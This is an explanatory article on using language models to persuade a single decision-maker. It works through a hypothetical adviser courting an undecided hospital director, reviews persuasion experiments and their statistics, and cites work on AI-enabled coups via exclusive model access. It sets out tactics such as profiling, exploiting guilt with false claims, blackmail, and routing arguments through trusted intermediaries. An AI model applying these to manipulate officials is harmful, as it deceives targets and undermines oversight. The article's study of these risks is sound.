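# AI-tailored persuasion aimed at individual directors and officials

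## What it means to aim persuasion at one known decision-maker

AI-tailored persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change a person's mind with messages fitted to that person. Most research on it concerns voters and consumers, whom campaigns and advertisers reach in the thousands or millions. A narrower use of the same tools is to persuade one person who controls a decision, such as a company director, a regulator or a legislator.

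In a hypothetical case, the seven directors of a regional hospital group will vote in three weeks on a merger with a larger chain. Three favor it, three oppose it, and one has not decided. She is a retired finance chief with a long public record: conference talks, letters to shareholders, testimony to a state senate committee, two long interviews, and the minutes of a university board on which she voted against a bond issue because she thought the debt was too large. An adviser to the larger chain wants her vote. He has all of this material and a good language model, an AI system that reads and writes text.

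The director is his target, the one named person whose decision a persuader wants to change. The folder is a profile, a record of one person's history, statements, contacts and inferred traits. A model could read her talks and guess at more traits, for example that she distrusts forecasts and asks about the worst case first.

A campaign to move public opinion knows little about each voter, mostly demographics and consumer data, and has the budget to give each one only a moment's attention. It loses almost nothing if any one voter is unmoved. The adviser, by contrast, knows his target by name and has read her testimony. He can put forty hours into a two-page letter, throw away thirty drafts and still consider the time well spent, because her vote may decide the outcome. But if the letter offends her, he has no second director to try.

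People researched their audiences long before AI. Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, recounts how Harry Truman sent observers ahead to each stop of his 1948 campaign train to find out what worried people there. A hospital chain could always afford to pay a clever person to study a single director for a month, so the usual claim about AI, that it makes such research cheap enough to do for everybody, has less force in her case. If AI changes anything here, it must be because the model reads more, drafts more or argues better than that person did.

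### Whom to approach, what to say, who says it

An AI system could begin by picking the undecided director rather than one of the six who have made up their minds. In *AI and Political Lobbying*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) imagined a system that maps the networks in a legislature, finds the undecided members of the committee that controls a bill, and shifts its effort to the majority party as a floor vote nears. It might also look for members who influence the leadership but have such a low public profile that few lobbyists compete for their attention. A persuader who chooses the right recipient could succeed with an ordinary message. Druckman therefore excludes the choice of audience from his definition of targeting, so sending general material to a key audience does not count. Under his definition, the persuader must deliberately match the message, its source or its setting to some feature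 of the recipient.

The adviser uses the profile to decide what to say. Personalization means changing the content of a message to fit what the persuader knows about its recipient. A generic message might argue that the merger will improve care and cut overheads. The personalized letter opens with the merged group's debt schedule, because the university minutes suggest that debt decides her votes. Teeny and Matz (2026), in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, sort studies of such messages by the source and type of the personal information, the complexity of the personalization and the way the message reaches the person. The type of information matters a good deal when comparing these studies with the director's case. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an article on the same work, separates demographic facts from records of behavior and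 from psychological information such as values and personality, and the adviser's folder contains a lot of the last two.

Microtargeting is a related practice, usually found in political campaigns, of sending different messages to small groups or individuals chosen using data about them. The definition in *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* (2026) covers both a single voter identified by home address or phone number and a group that shares a religion or a postcode. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) point out in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* that the practice depends on different people responding differently to different messages. If everybody found the same argument strongest, an adviser could send a director that argument without knowing anything about the director.

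The letter also needs a named sender, who might be the adviser, a fellow director she has known for twenty years, a nurse at one of the hospitals, or a chatbot that identifies itself as one. A source effect is the change in a message's influence that comes from who delivers it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) isolates this choice by using two almost identical descriptions of persuasive outreach, one with a human campaigner making contact and the other with an AI campaign chatbot. Schneier and Sanders expected lobbying to keep needing human insiders who can walk the halls of a legislature, however much AI helped with strategy and drafting. The equivalent for a board is someone whose call the director will take, and her profile may well show who that is.

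If the director votes yes, the adviser may credit his letter when she was actually persuaded by the friend who handed it to her, or when he had simply picked the one director who was open to the idea. Anecdotes about successful AI persuasion rarely include enough detail to show which explanation is right.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines "persuasion" as any influence on belief or action that a person can, at least in theory, resist. The term covers both manipulation and rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. The debt schedule is rational persuasion if it is accurate and complete, since the director can check the figures and the argument fails if they are wrong.

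Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. Suppose the adviser's profile of the director shows that she still blames herself for layoffs at her old company. He has the model write a letter that dwells on those layoffs and falsely claims that the hospitals will start dismissing nurses in the spring unless the merger passes. He is exploiting her guilt with the same profile he used to choose which honest argument to lead with.

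Coercion uses threats to change what a person does without changing what the person believes. Suppose the adviser finds a consulting fee that the director failed to disclose, and tells her he will report it unless she votes yes. Kiener's *Coercion* describes a view on which such blackmail is illegitimate, even though reporting the offense would be legitimate, because the blackmailer ties the report to an unrelated demand. Promising her a seat on the merged board would instead be an offer, because it would make her better off. Many theorists hold that only threats coerce, though the promise might still be a bribe.

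Coercion and manipulation differ in what happens to the victim's reasoning. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes coercion as leaving a person's capacity to decide intact, so that the person rationally takes the only acceptable option the coercer has left open. A director blackmailed into voting for a merger would still report the same doubts about it in an anonymous questionnaire after the vote, so a study that measures only opinions would miss the coercion.

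The line between rational persuasion and manipulation is harder to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most theories into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds counterexamples to each. Nagging and peer pressure, for example, need no trickery. If a board chair truthfully tells a director that a no vote will upset the chair, that may count as manipulation under a pressure theory but would not under the other two.

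Personalization makes it even harder to separate persuasion from manipulation. The political theorist Keith Dowding, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposes ideal conditions for democratic persuasion that forbid appeals to reasons the persuader does not accept. An adviser who asks a model for whatever argument will move a particular director breaks that rule if he does not believe the argument, even if every figure in it is correct. A good deal of ordinary lobbying presumably breaks it too, so the rule may be too strict, or that lobbying may be wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that many real interactions mix rational and manipulative elements. This mixture also makes manipulation hard to measure. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call the outcome of their experiments "persuasive efficacy" because a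 change of belief after a chat may reflect honest arguments, manipulative ones or both.

### What the language model does

The adviser can have a model write the message. He puts the profile, the goal and some instructions into the prompt, which is the text the model reads before it writes. He then edits the draft, and a person delivers it. Hackenburg and Margetts built a small version of this for their experiment. Their web application put up to nine facts that a participant had reported about their demographics and politics into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4, which wrote a message of about 200 words for that participant. The adviser's prompt could hold thirty years of speeches. The director may never learn that a model helped write the letter, and she will judge it as the work of whoever signed it.

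He can also have the model talk with her directly. El-Sayed and colleagues see a new kind of risk here, because a model can adjust to each reply, a long exchange allows influence in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews most of the conversation. The director may also tell the chatbot what worries her, which would fill gaps in the profile. Getting her to talk to it is harder than in a study, where volunteers have agreed to chat, because a director three weeks from a contested vote has good reason to ignore a stranger's chatbot. Alternatively, a person she knows could type the messages while a model suggests the replies.

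AI developers are unusual among possible persuaders because their leaders may have stronger models than the directors and officials who oversee them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how small groups might use AI to seize power, notes that companies use models internally for months before releasing them. It argues that chief executives could demand unrestricted and unmonitored access to the strongest models, on grounds such as their own productivity, and it lists persuasion among the capabilities at stake. This position, in which a few people can use AI capabilities that others do not have, is called exclusive access. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) raises a related concern, that contests of persuasion could come to depend on access to the most powerful systems. If the undecided director sat on the board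 of an AI company and its chief executive took the adviser's place, she might have no comparable model with which to check the letter.

### How to read a persuasion experiment

The hospital director votes once, and nobody can observe how she would have voted without the letter. Researchers get around this by comparing groups of people. In a randomized experiment, they choose at random who receives the persuasive message. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in everything else, so any later difference in their opinions comes from the message, apart from some chance variation.

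The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues follow the usual design. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a randomly assigned partner, human or AI, and then rated the stance again. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, so that they too spent time in a conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final opinion between the people who met a persuader and the control group. In a hypothetical case where the first group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 percentage points.

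In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that favored one side. Their comparison therefore measures how much a conversation with a model adds to one-sided reading, not the effect of persuasion compared with no persuasion.

The effect of personalization should be measured against a generic message. If a personalized letter moves readers by 7 points and a generic one moves them by 6, personalization added only one point. Hackenburg and Margetts also showed some participants messages that GPT-4 had tailored to the wrong attributes. If those messages do as well as the accurate ones, correct information about the reader is probably not what moves people.

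Another set of participants would have produced a slightly different figure, so researchers report a range around it. A 95% confidence interval contains the effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well, provided the assumptions behind the analysis hold. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that, over many valid uses, 95% of the intervals the method produces will contain the true effect. This does not mean that any particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. If the one-point gain from personalization had an interval from −2 to 4, the data would be compatible with a useful gain, no gain or some harm.

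That would be a null result, meaning that the study found no effect distinguishable from zero. It would not prove that the effect is zero. Halsey (2025) says in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that around half of scientific papers confuse the two. He describes one remedy, which is to decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter and then check whether the interval excludes effects that large. Suppose a gain under 2 points would not matter. An interval from −0.5 to 1 then rules out a gain worth having, while the interval from −2 to 4 leaves the question open until someone collects more data. The choice of threshold is a judgment about the use, and a campaign with a million voters to reach has no reason to choose the same one as the adviser.

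## Why results on crowds do not settle the case of one target

Personal information about readers has usually added little to AI persuasion in experiments on volunteers. Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage for accurately tailored messages over the best generic one, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) found no advantage for customized messages or for a live exchange with the model. But messages fitted to personality or values have beaten generic ones in some of the studies that *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews. None of these results can establish whether an adviser who wants the undecided hospital director's vote has a folder on her that would help him persuade her. They are averages over many people about whom the researchers knew a few facts, while he knows a great deal about the one person he wants to persuade.

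### When a profile can help

The effect of a message on a person is the opinion they hold after reading it minus the opinion they would have held without it. An experiment on a crowd estimates the average effect of a message over everyone who read it, and the best generic message is the one with the highest average. Personalization improves on that message only if another message works better on some people and the persuader can identify those people from their profiles.

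Some people change their minds more easily than others, but the same message can still work best for all of them. Suppose a letter about debt moves the director by 3 points and a letter about patient care moves her by 2, while the same letters move a more persuadable colleague by 9 and 6. The debt letter works better on both. Their profiles might help the adviser decide whom to approach, but would not change what he writes.

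*When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) illustrates the point with a shop that texts its customers either "sale ends today" or a warning that few items remain. In the first made-up experiment, poorer customers spend more after the stock warning and richer ones spend more after the sale message. Sending everyone the stock warning brings in 26.5 per customer, and choosing the message by income brings in 26.9. In the second, responses vary with income exactly as before, but the stock warning is so much stronger that it brings in more at practically every income, and the shop earns 31.5 per customer whether it personalizes or not.

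Shchetkina and Berman then applied five methods of personalization to two large trials of text messages encouraging flu shots, the first with 22 messages and the second with 19. Compared with sending everybody the best single message, personalization improved results by 4% in the first trial and 18% in the second. They attribute much of the difference to better personal data. According to an earlier draft, *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Targeting?* (2024), the first trial had 12 facts about each patient, while the second had 22, including whether the patient had received flu shots in each of several past years. That is mildly encouraging for the adviser, whose folder is also largely a record of past decisions. But the flu researchers could see how tens of thousands of other people had responded to the same messages. The adviser has no comparable data, because nobody has sent merger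 letters to tens of thousands of hospital directors.

### A simple model of the gain

A small model can show how much a profile might be worth. Suppose the adviser has k drafts, all equally effective on average, and write the effect of draft m on person i as

t(i,m) = a + b(i) + e(i,m)

Here a is the average effect, b(i) is how persuadable person i is in general, and e(i,m) is how well draft m suits that person. The term e(i,m) follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation s, a measure of spread, and is independent across drafts. Since a and b(i) are the same for all k drafts, only e(i,m) affects the choice among them.

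The adviser cannot see e, so he predicts it from the profile. Put his predictions on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, call the prediction for a given draft z, and let r be the correlation between predictions and truth. A draft with prediction z then has an expected e of r × s × z. He sends the draft with the highest z. On average that z equals the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, so

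expected gain = r × s × (expected maximum of k standard normals)

The baseline is a draft chosen without regard to the reader, for which the expected e is zero. Plant breeders use the same formula to forecast the improvement from selecting on predicted merit. *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* gives this improvement as selection intensity times accuracy times standard deviation.

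*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the expected gap between the highest and lowest draws as 3.078 standard deviations for ten draws and 5.015 for a hundred. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the expected maximum is half the gap, or 1.539 and 2.508. The gains below use an s of 3 percentage points for illustration.

| Accuracy of the predictions | Best of 10 drafts | Best of 100 drafts |
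|---|---|---|
| r = 0.2 | 0.9 points | 1.5 points |
| r = 0.6 | 2.8 points | 4.5 points |

The top left figure, 0.9 points, is so small that many experiments would report it as a null result. The bottom right figure is five times as large. Most of that difference comes from accuracy, because tripling r triples the gain, while writing ten times as many drafts raises it by only 63%. In practice the extra drafts would probably add less, because the formula treats them as independent, and a hundred letters from one model about one merger will resemble each other.

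No one has measured r for rich profiles, so 0.6 and 0.2 are both guesses. Researchers could measure it with a few hundred people who have such profiles. A model would predict which of several letters would suit each person, and the researchers would assign the letters at random. If r were well above zero, people who happened to get the letter predicted to suit them would be persuaded more than the rest.

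A small average gain in a crowd could reflect a small r or a small s. If s is small, even perfect knowledge of the director would help the adviser little. But if s is large, and r was small only because the researchers knew little beyond age and party, more information about the director could help a great deal.

There is some evidence for a small s. Druckman describes an analysis by Alexander Coppock and colleagues of 27 survey experiments on persuasion, in which none of six characteristics, such as age, education and party, changed how people responded. Druckman objects that the messages were generic and that the characteristics left out people's motives and most of their identities. The objection is fair, but it shows only that s might not be small. Adding facts about the target has not always helped, either. David Rand told MIT News in 2023 that his team's targeting on one attribute had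 worked as well as targeting on several. However, even several attributes provide far less information about a target than thirty years of speeches would.

People may also be unable to predict which message will work. Hewitt (2022), in *What's at stake in political messaging?*, drew on a set of large randomized survey experiments and found that no theory he tested could reliably separate strong messages from weak ones. Tailoring the language to subgroups gave mixed results across issues. A language model may predict better than those theories did, but that would need to be tested.

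Hewitt also found that one message may be many times more effective than another for the same purpose, so we shouldn't assume that all drafts are equally good on average. These differences make personalization less valuable. Suppose the adviser has two letters, s is still 3, and he knows exactly how each letter would affect the director. If the letters are equally good on average, his gain over a generic choice is 1.7 points by the formula. If one is 4 points better on average, his gain over simply sending that one falls to about 0.4 by Shchetkina and Berman's version of the calculation, because the weaker letter is now the better choice for few people. Their simulations also show that adding messages can sometimes reduce the gain from personalization, since a longer list is more likely to include a message that is at or near the best for almost everyone. The adviser might do better to test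 his letters on a few thousand volunteers and send the director the most effective one.

### How an average can hide opposite effects

Suppose a letter that opens with the debt schedule raises support for the merger by 6 points among half its readers, who find it candid, and lowers support by 6 points among the other half, who find it alarming. An experiment would show an average effect of zero, but the letter would still be useful to the adviser if he knew that the director belonged to the first half.

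A letter that affects nobody also has an average effect of zero. After any null result, even one for a useless letter, someone could say that the letter might have worked on people like the target, so that possibility is not evidence that she would respond.

Medical researchers have argued about this for years, because doctors want to know which patients a drug helps. Norbury and Seymour (2018), in *Response heterogeneity*, explain why an ordinary trial cannot show this. The control group shows the average outcome without the drug, but nothing shows what would have happened to a particular treated patient without it. Someone who improved might have improved anyway. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* uses a simulated trial of 30 patients to show how easy it is to look only at the treated patients, rank them and label some as responders, even though outcomes in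 the placebo group vary as well. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* calls most talk of responders and non-responders "articles of faith".

If a treatment affects people differently, outcomes should usually be more spread out in the treated group than in the control group, so researchers can look for a wider spread as an indirect sign. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* accepts this as screening evidence, though not as proof, because dropouts and measurement quirks can also widen the spread. The signal is also weak. If opinions in the control group have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the split reaction to the debt letter is unrelated to readers' prior opinions, the treated group's standard deviation rises only to 20.9. An experiment would need roughly four thousand people in each group to detect that difference reliably.

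Researchers can find opposite effects much more easily when they have recorded the trait that divides people. Druckman cites a study by Alejandro Flores and Alexander Coppock in which Spanish-language campaign advertisements raised support for candidates among bilingual people and lowered it among people who spoke only English. The dividing trait was obvious, and a campaign could have used it by knowing one fact about each voter. The adviser's hope depends on some less obvious trait in the director's record, and the adviser would need separate evidence that people with that trait respond as expected.

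### From one vote to the outcome

A small shift in opinion matters more when one person's vote decides the outcome. The other six hospital directors split three to three, so the undecided director is a pivotal member, meaning her vote decides the result. If the adviser raises her chance of voting yes from 40% to 50%, the merger's chance of passing also rises from 40% to 50%.

Now suppose that only two directors are firmly in favor and two firmly against. Three are undecided, each has a 40% chance of voting yes, and the merger needs two of their votes. If they decide independently, the chance that all three vote yes is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, and the chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 28.8%. The merger therefore has a 35.2% chance of passing. Making the same 10-point change in one director, from 40% to 50%, raises this to 40%, a gain of 4.8 points. The gain is smaller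 than 10 points because her vote now matters only when the other two undecided directors split, which happens 48% of the time.

In general, the change in the chance that a vote passes is the change in a member's chance of voting yes multiplied by the chance that the member is pivotal. Concentrating on one person can therefore be a mistake. If a good generic letter raised each of the three undecided directors' chance of voting yes from 40% to 44%, the merger's chance would rise to 41%, slightly higher than if one director's chance rose by 10 points. Real directors also talk to each other, so persuading one could help persuade another, or could prompt a colleague to organize the opposition.

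The gains in the model are points of opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, not probabilities of a vote. Suppose the director will vote yes if her support for the merger on the day is above 50, and the adviser estimates it at 47.5, with a standard deviation of 10. She then has about a 40% chance of voting yes, and a gain of 4.5 points would raise it to 58%. If he instead estimates her support at 45, with a standard deviation of 20, her chance is again about 40%, but the same gain would raise it only to 49%. A gain of 0.9 points would add about 3.5 percentage points to her chance of voting yes in the first case and less than 2 in the second.

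Even that conversion holds only if she votes as she thinks. A director may come to like a merger and still vote against it because she promised the chair she would, or the lawyers advised delay. The letter's effect may also fade in the three weeks before the vote.

### What works against the persuader

The adviser will never find out what effect his letter had on the director. Norbury and Seymour describe the trial design that can identify how individual patients respond to a drug. Each patient takes both the drug and a placebo, more than once, with time in between for the drug to wear off. Such trials are rare even in medicine, and the assumption that the effect wears off is doubtful for treatments like psychotherapy. It clearly fails for a letter, because the director cannot return to the state he was in before reading it.

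The adviser also has few retries. In three weeks he might have time for two or three approaches, and his target will read the second in light of the first. A campaign can try twenty messages on different samples and keep the best. Hewitt found that randomized experiments could identify strong messages even where theory could not, but the adviser cannot run one on a single person, so he has to do without the method that has worked best.

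A wrong guess may leave the adviser worse off than a generic letter would. The simple model leaves out this loss, because predictions with r = 0 produce a gain of zero. In the two studies of AI-written donation appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), messages personalized for the wrong kind of reader consistently did worse than generic ones, while correctly personalized messages beat generic ones in only one study. Suppose a right guess about the director gains 2 points over a generic letter and a wrong one loses 3. The adviser then needs to be right more than 60% of the time for personalizing to be worthwhile. A letter that misreads her vote against the university bond issue could easily lose more than 3 points, because she would know he had gone through the minutes and misunderstood them.

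Even accurate and relevant material can make someone less likely to support the sender's side. Eldar and Hidir (2025), in *Political Influence Through Microtargeting*, model political content as something that prompts voters to work out what they want. In their example, a voter called Lucy leans toward candidate A and has a 73% chance of voting for him. Seeing some content will most likely raise that chance to 81%, but it may lower it to 40%, and the average effect is a drop of about 1%. Candidate A does better to send the content to Ryan, who leans toward the other candidate and may become less enthusiastic about him. The result depends on voters being free not to vote, which directors usually are not, so it does not apply directly to a board. Still, there seems to be a similar risk in sending material to a director who already agrees. One of the three directors who favor the merger might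 read a careful letter about debt and start to worry about it.

Private messages are especially attractive to a persuader facing several undecided people. Eldar and Hidir describe a model by Maria Titova in which a candidate sends each voter a different true message about his platform. He can win elections that he would lose if everyone saw the same messages, because he appeals to the left and the right at once. The adviser could likewise send the debt schedule to one undecided director and the plans for a new cancer ward to another, both accurate, though this works less well if the two directors compare letters.

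If the larger chain's adviser is exposed, he could lose more than the vote. *Microtargeting and voters' unawareness* (van Gils, Müller and Prüfer, 2026) reports laboratory games in which an informed interest group sent voters messages that might be true or false. When voters learned which side the group was on, they trusted true messages more and false ones less. Making all messages public without revealing the sender's side did not prevent manipulation, and in some cases it led to worse decisions. Manipulation was prevented only when the messages were public and voters also knew the sender's side. A director who knows that a letter comes from the larger chain's adviser can discount it. She is more vulnerable if the argument reaches her through a friend who does not mention where it came from.

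Knowing that they are being targeted may protect people less. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people pop-up warnings about advertisements matched to their personality. Across three studies, the matched advertisements kept their advantage. But a pop-up about an advertisement is much milder than learning that a company has compiled a file on you. A director who found such a file could read it out at the next board meeting, and the adviser might then lose supporters among her colleagues. How often such discoveries backfire, and how badly, is unknown.

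The opponents of the merger can also write to her. Eldar and Hidir describe a model by Burkhard Schipper and Hee Yeul Woo in which two candidates know every voter's preferences and can truthfully reveal their platforms to chosen individuals. In the model, voters get all the relevant information, because whatever one candidate wants to keep from a voter, the other wants that voter to know. If the adviser's letter leaves out the chain's record of closing rural clinics, the opponents have good reason to tell her about it. There is little evidence on the effect of rival messages. Druckman mentions an experiment by Todd Hartman and Christopher Weber on whether a hate group should be allowed to rally. People found an argument more persuasive when it came from someone who shared their ideology, but this effect was less clear when they also heard the competing argument.

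If the two sides' effects simply add up, the net effect is the difference between them. Opponents with an equally good profile and the same model would cancel the adviser's 4.5 points. Opponents who managed only the weaker case's 0.9 points would leave him 3.6 ahead. A persuader therefore has reason to seek better tools than his rivals have or a target they have overlooked, like the low-profile legislators in *AI and Political Lobbying*, though rivals are unlikely to overlook the last undecided director before a contested merger vote.

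## Experiments on one-way messages matched to the reader

The adviser's letter to the undecided director is a one-way message, because it doesn't change in response to what she thinks as she reads it. Experiments on one-way messages are fairly easy to run, since they need only a survey, some volunteers and a text or video to show them.

Much of the apparent disagreement between studies arises because researchers measure different things. Some ask readers how persuasive the message was. Others measure attitude change by asking about the issue itself and comparing the answers with a control group's. A few record behavior, such as giving money. These measures can give different results, because a director could call a letter well argued and still think the merger a mistake. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) cites a meta-analysis (a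 study that pools the results of earlier ones) that found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings of persuasiveness and measures of attitude or intention. At that correlation, ratings account for only about a sixth of the variation in attitudes or intentions.

### Choosing an advertisement for each person

*Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), examined how much a campaign could gain by showing different people different advertisements. It is one of the largest tests of political targeting, though it did not use AI to write anything. According to MIT News, more than 23,000 people took part in the first phase, in 2022. A control group received basic information about a policy, either an immigration bill (the US Citizenship Act of 2021) or a universal basic income, and everyone else watched one of many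 video advertisements for it. The researchers then trained a machine-learning model on the results to predict which advertisement would work best on people with particular traits.

In the second phase, over 5,000 people received the basic information, an advertisement chosen at random, the advertisement that had done best overall, or the one the model picked for someone like them based on one to four traits, such as party, ideology, age and moral values.

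When the model chose advertisements using one trait of the reader, they changed support for the policy 70% more than the best single advertisement did. Adding more traits brought no further gain. How much this matters in practice depends on how well the best advertisement worked. If it moved people by 3 points, targeting would add about 2 more. The gain also differed a lot between the two policies. In another experiment, the campaign could show different people advertisements about different issues. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes the paper's conclusion that this did no better than sending everyone one well-tested advertisement, though it clearly beat sending untested ones.

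Knowing a single trait was useful here because data from thousands of people had already shown how those with that trait responded. If the adviser tests his letters on volunteers, he could get similar data without the director's folder by recruiting many retired finance managers, and then send her whichever letter works best on them.

### Messages that GPT-4 wrote for each reader

Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether a language model could personalize messages without any such trial data. In July 2023, GPT-4 wrote messages on four issues (digital privacy, renewable energy, sanctions on China and support for NATO), and 8,587 people in the United States completed the experiment. About 64% of them read a message based on one to nine facts about themselves, 16% read a generic message, 10% read a message based on false facts about themselves, and the rest read no message. Everyone then answered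 five questions measuring their attitude toward the issue.

Averaged over the four issues, the generic messages moved people by 6.20 points, the accurately personalized ones by 4.83 and the wrongly personalized ones by 3.12. If generic and accurately personalized messages worked equally well, a gap at least as large as the one between them would occur by chance about 23% of the time (reported P = 0.226). A 95% confidence interval calculated from that P-value puts the gain from accurate personalization between roughly −3.6 and 0.9 points. This result is hard to reconcile with an average gain of more than about one point, at least for GPT-4 with this prompt and these facts.

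The generic message moved people more than the personalized one on sanctions (11.94 points versus 7.29) and NATO (8.37 versus 5.62). On digital privacy, the personalized message moved people more (8.02 versus 6.37), but that difference could be due to chance. On renewable energy, no message had a detectable effect, probably because nearly everyone already supported it.

On NATO, a message based on false facts about the reader moved people by only 0.96 points, far less than one based on true facts, so GPT-4 was evidently using the information. Yet the generic message beat both. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest this may be because the usual training on human feedback pushes chatbots toward the most common view in each group. A message for a Democrat would then address a stereotype of a Democrat. Similarly, a letter that suits retired finance chiefs in general might irritate the one who receives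 it.

Giving the model more facts did not clearly help. Each additional fact raised the effect by an estimated 0.13 points, which was not distinguishable from zero, and messages based on nine facts did no better than messages based on one. People aged 46 or over responded more to the personalized messages than younger people did, but this does not show that the older readers would have responded less to a generic message.

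In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Lisa Argyle and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different design. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 on whether teachers' political views belong in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's starting position in a generic message, a message tailored to their demographics and politics, or a short conversation. The researchers asked the same three policy questions before and after. Most versions shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points. Neither the tailored message nor the conversation clearly beat the generic message, which the researchers had predicted would be the weakest. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points, so they could have missed a smaller advantage.

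Argyle and colleagues also had a newer model summarize the core argument of every text, to check that the comparison was fair. The arguments largely overlapped across versions, which suggests that GPT-4 mostly gave tailored readers the same case in different words. The adviser's plan to lead with debt would change the argument itself. The researchers acknowledge that some hard-to-obtain background information might have changed more minds than the facts they used.

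### Messages matched to personality

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that the null result of the GPT-4 experiment was to be expected, because the experiment relied on simple demographics and not on people's psychology. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) called this objection puzzling. They wrote that party, age and race strongly shape political views and are the facts that campaigns really have. They agreed, however, that AI personalization might work with richer data about the targets. Their point about what campaigns have does not apply as well to the hospital director, since the adviser has a great deal of material from which to guess at her psychology.

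*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence for psychological matching. Its seven small studies, with 1,788 participants in total, used GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT to write advertisements, health messages and climate appeals for people with particular personalities or moral outlooks. Participants rated the messages, and in some studies said how much they would pay or donate, though nobody paid anything. Of 33 tests, 30 gave results in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

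Most of these tests cannot show that personalizing a message makes it better than a generic one. In the first study, for example, people compared an iPhone advertisement written for extraverts with one written for introverts, and extraverts tended to prefer the first. They may have done so because the matching advertisement was unusually good or because the other was unusually bad. Matz and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

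Their last study included generic advertisements for comparison. They invited back 297 people whose personalities they had measured six to nine months earlier. ChatGPT wrote each person an advertisement for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, both fitted to that person's most unusual trait. Counting only the first advertisement people saw for each product, the personalized Rome version scored 0.43 points higher than the generic one on a seven-point scale, and people said they would spend $117 more on the trip. The personalized sneaker version scored 0.17 points higher and raised stated spending by about $5, but both sneaker differences could have been due to chance.

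Matz and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that a trip has more aspects to personalize than a pair of shoes. If so, this would help the adviser, because a hospital merger also has many aspects, including debt, jobs, patient care and control of the board.

The researchers had wanted to give ChatGPT each person's full personality profile, but it tended to write a separate sentence for each trait, such as openness, extraversion or conscientiousness, instead of combining them into one appeal. They got more focused advertisements by giving it a single trait. A current model would presumably do better, but an adviser with thirty years of speeches in his folder should still check that his draft doesn't just list everything he found.

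Simchon and colleagues asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rewrite real political advertisements from Facebook for people high or low in one trait, openness to experience. About 800 people in the UK then rated each model's advertisements for persuasiveness on a five-point scale. For each standard deviation of mismatch between reader and advertisement, ratings fell by 0.03 points for ChatGPT's versions and by 0.01 points for GPT-3's, a drop not distinguishable from zero. The drop was somewhat larger for the original human-made advertisements, at 0.07 to 0.08 points. In later work by the same group, Carrella and colleagues added warnings and again compared how persuasive people found the advertisements.

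Simchon and colleagues calculated from their result that better matching would persuade an additional 2,490 out of every 100,000 people. But they counted people as persuaded if they rated an advertisement above the middle of the scale, which is much less than changing a vote. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, replotted their data and found that the differences between advertisements were far larger than the effect of personalization, and the differences between readers were larger still. He also describes research by David Broockman and colleagues in which political professionals were no better than the public at predicting which messages would persuade. An adviser may therefore make a larger mistake by trusting his own judgment about which letter is strongest than by ignoring the director's personality.

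Small effects can matter in an election, where a campaign reaches millions of people. In slides from a talk, hosted online by the Dutch research institute CWI, Stephan Lewandowsky says a correlation of 0.1 is negligible for a particular event but not at scale. The director's vote is a particular event, so the adviser can ignore personalization if all it offers is a match to her openness to experience.

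### Donations, savings and newer models

The models in these AI experiments are several generations old, so as a measure of AI's abilities, the results mostly show what it could do at the time. Newer studies have used somewhat better models, and a few have measured what people do with real money.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* reports two donation experiments by John Caffier, Olga Stavrova and Bennett Kleinberg, with 658 and 642 participants. Each participant received a ten-cent bonus and read six short social media posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity. They could keep the money or split it among the charities, and the researchers made the donations. GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to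 a very different sort of person. For example, an older religious conservative man might get a post meant for a young secular liberal woman.

In the first experiment, correctly personalized posts raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly personalized posts raised less. In the second, correctly personalized posts did better than generic ones, receiving an average of 13.7% of the bonus compared with 11.1%, while wrongly personalized posts received about the same as generic ones, at 11.0%.

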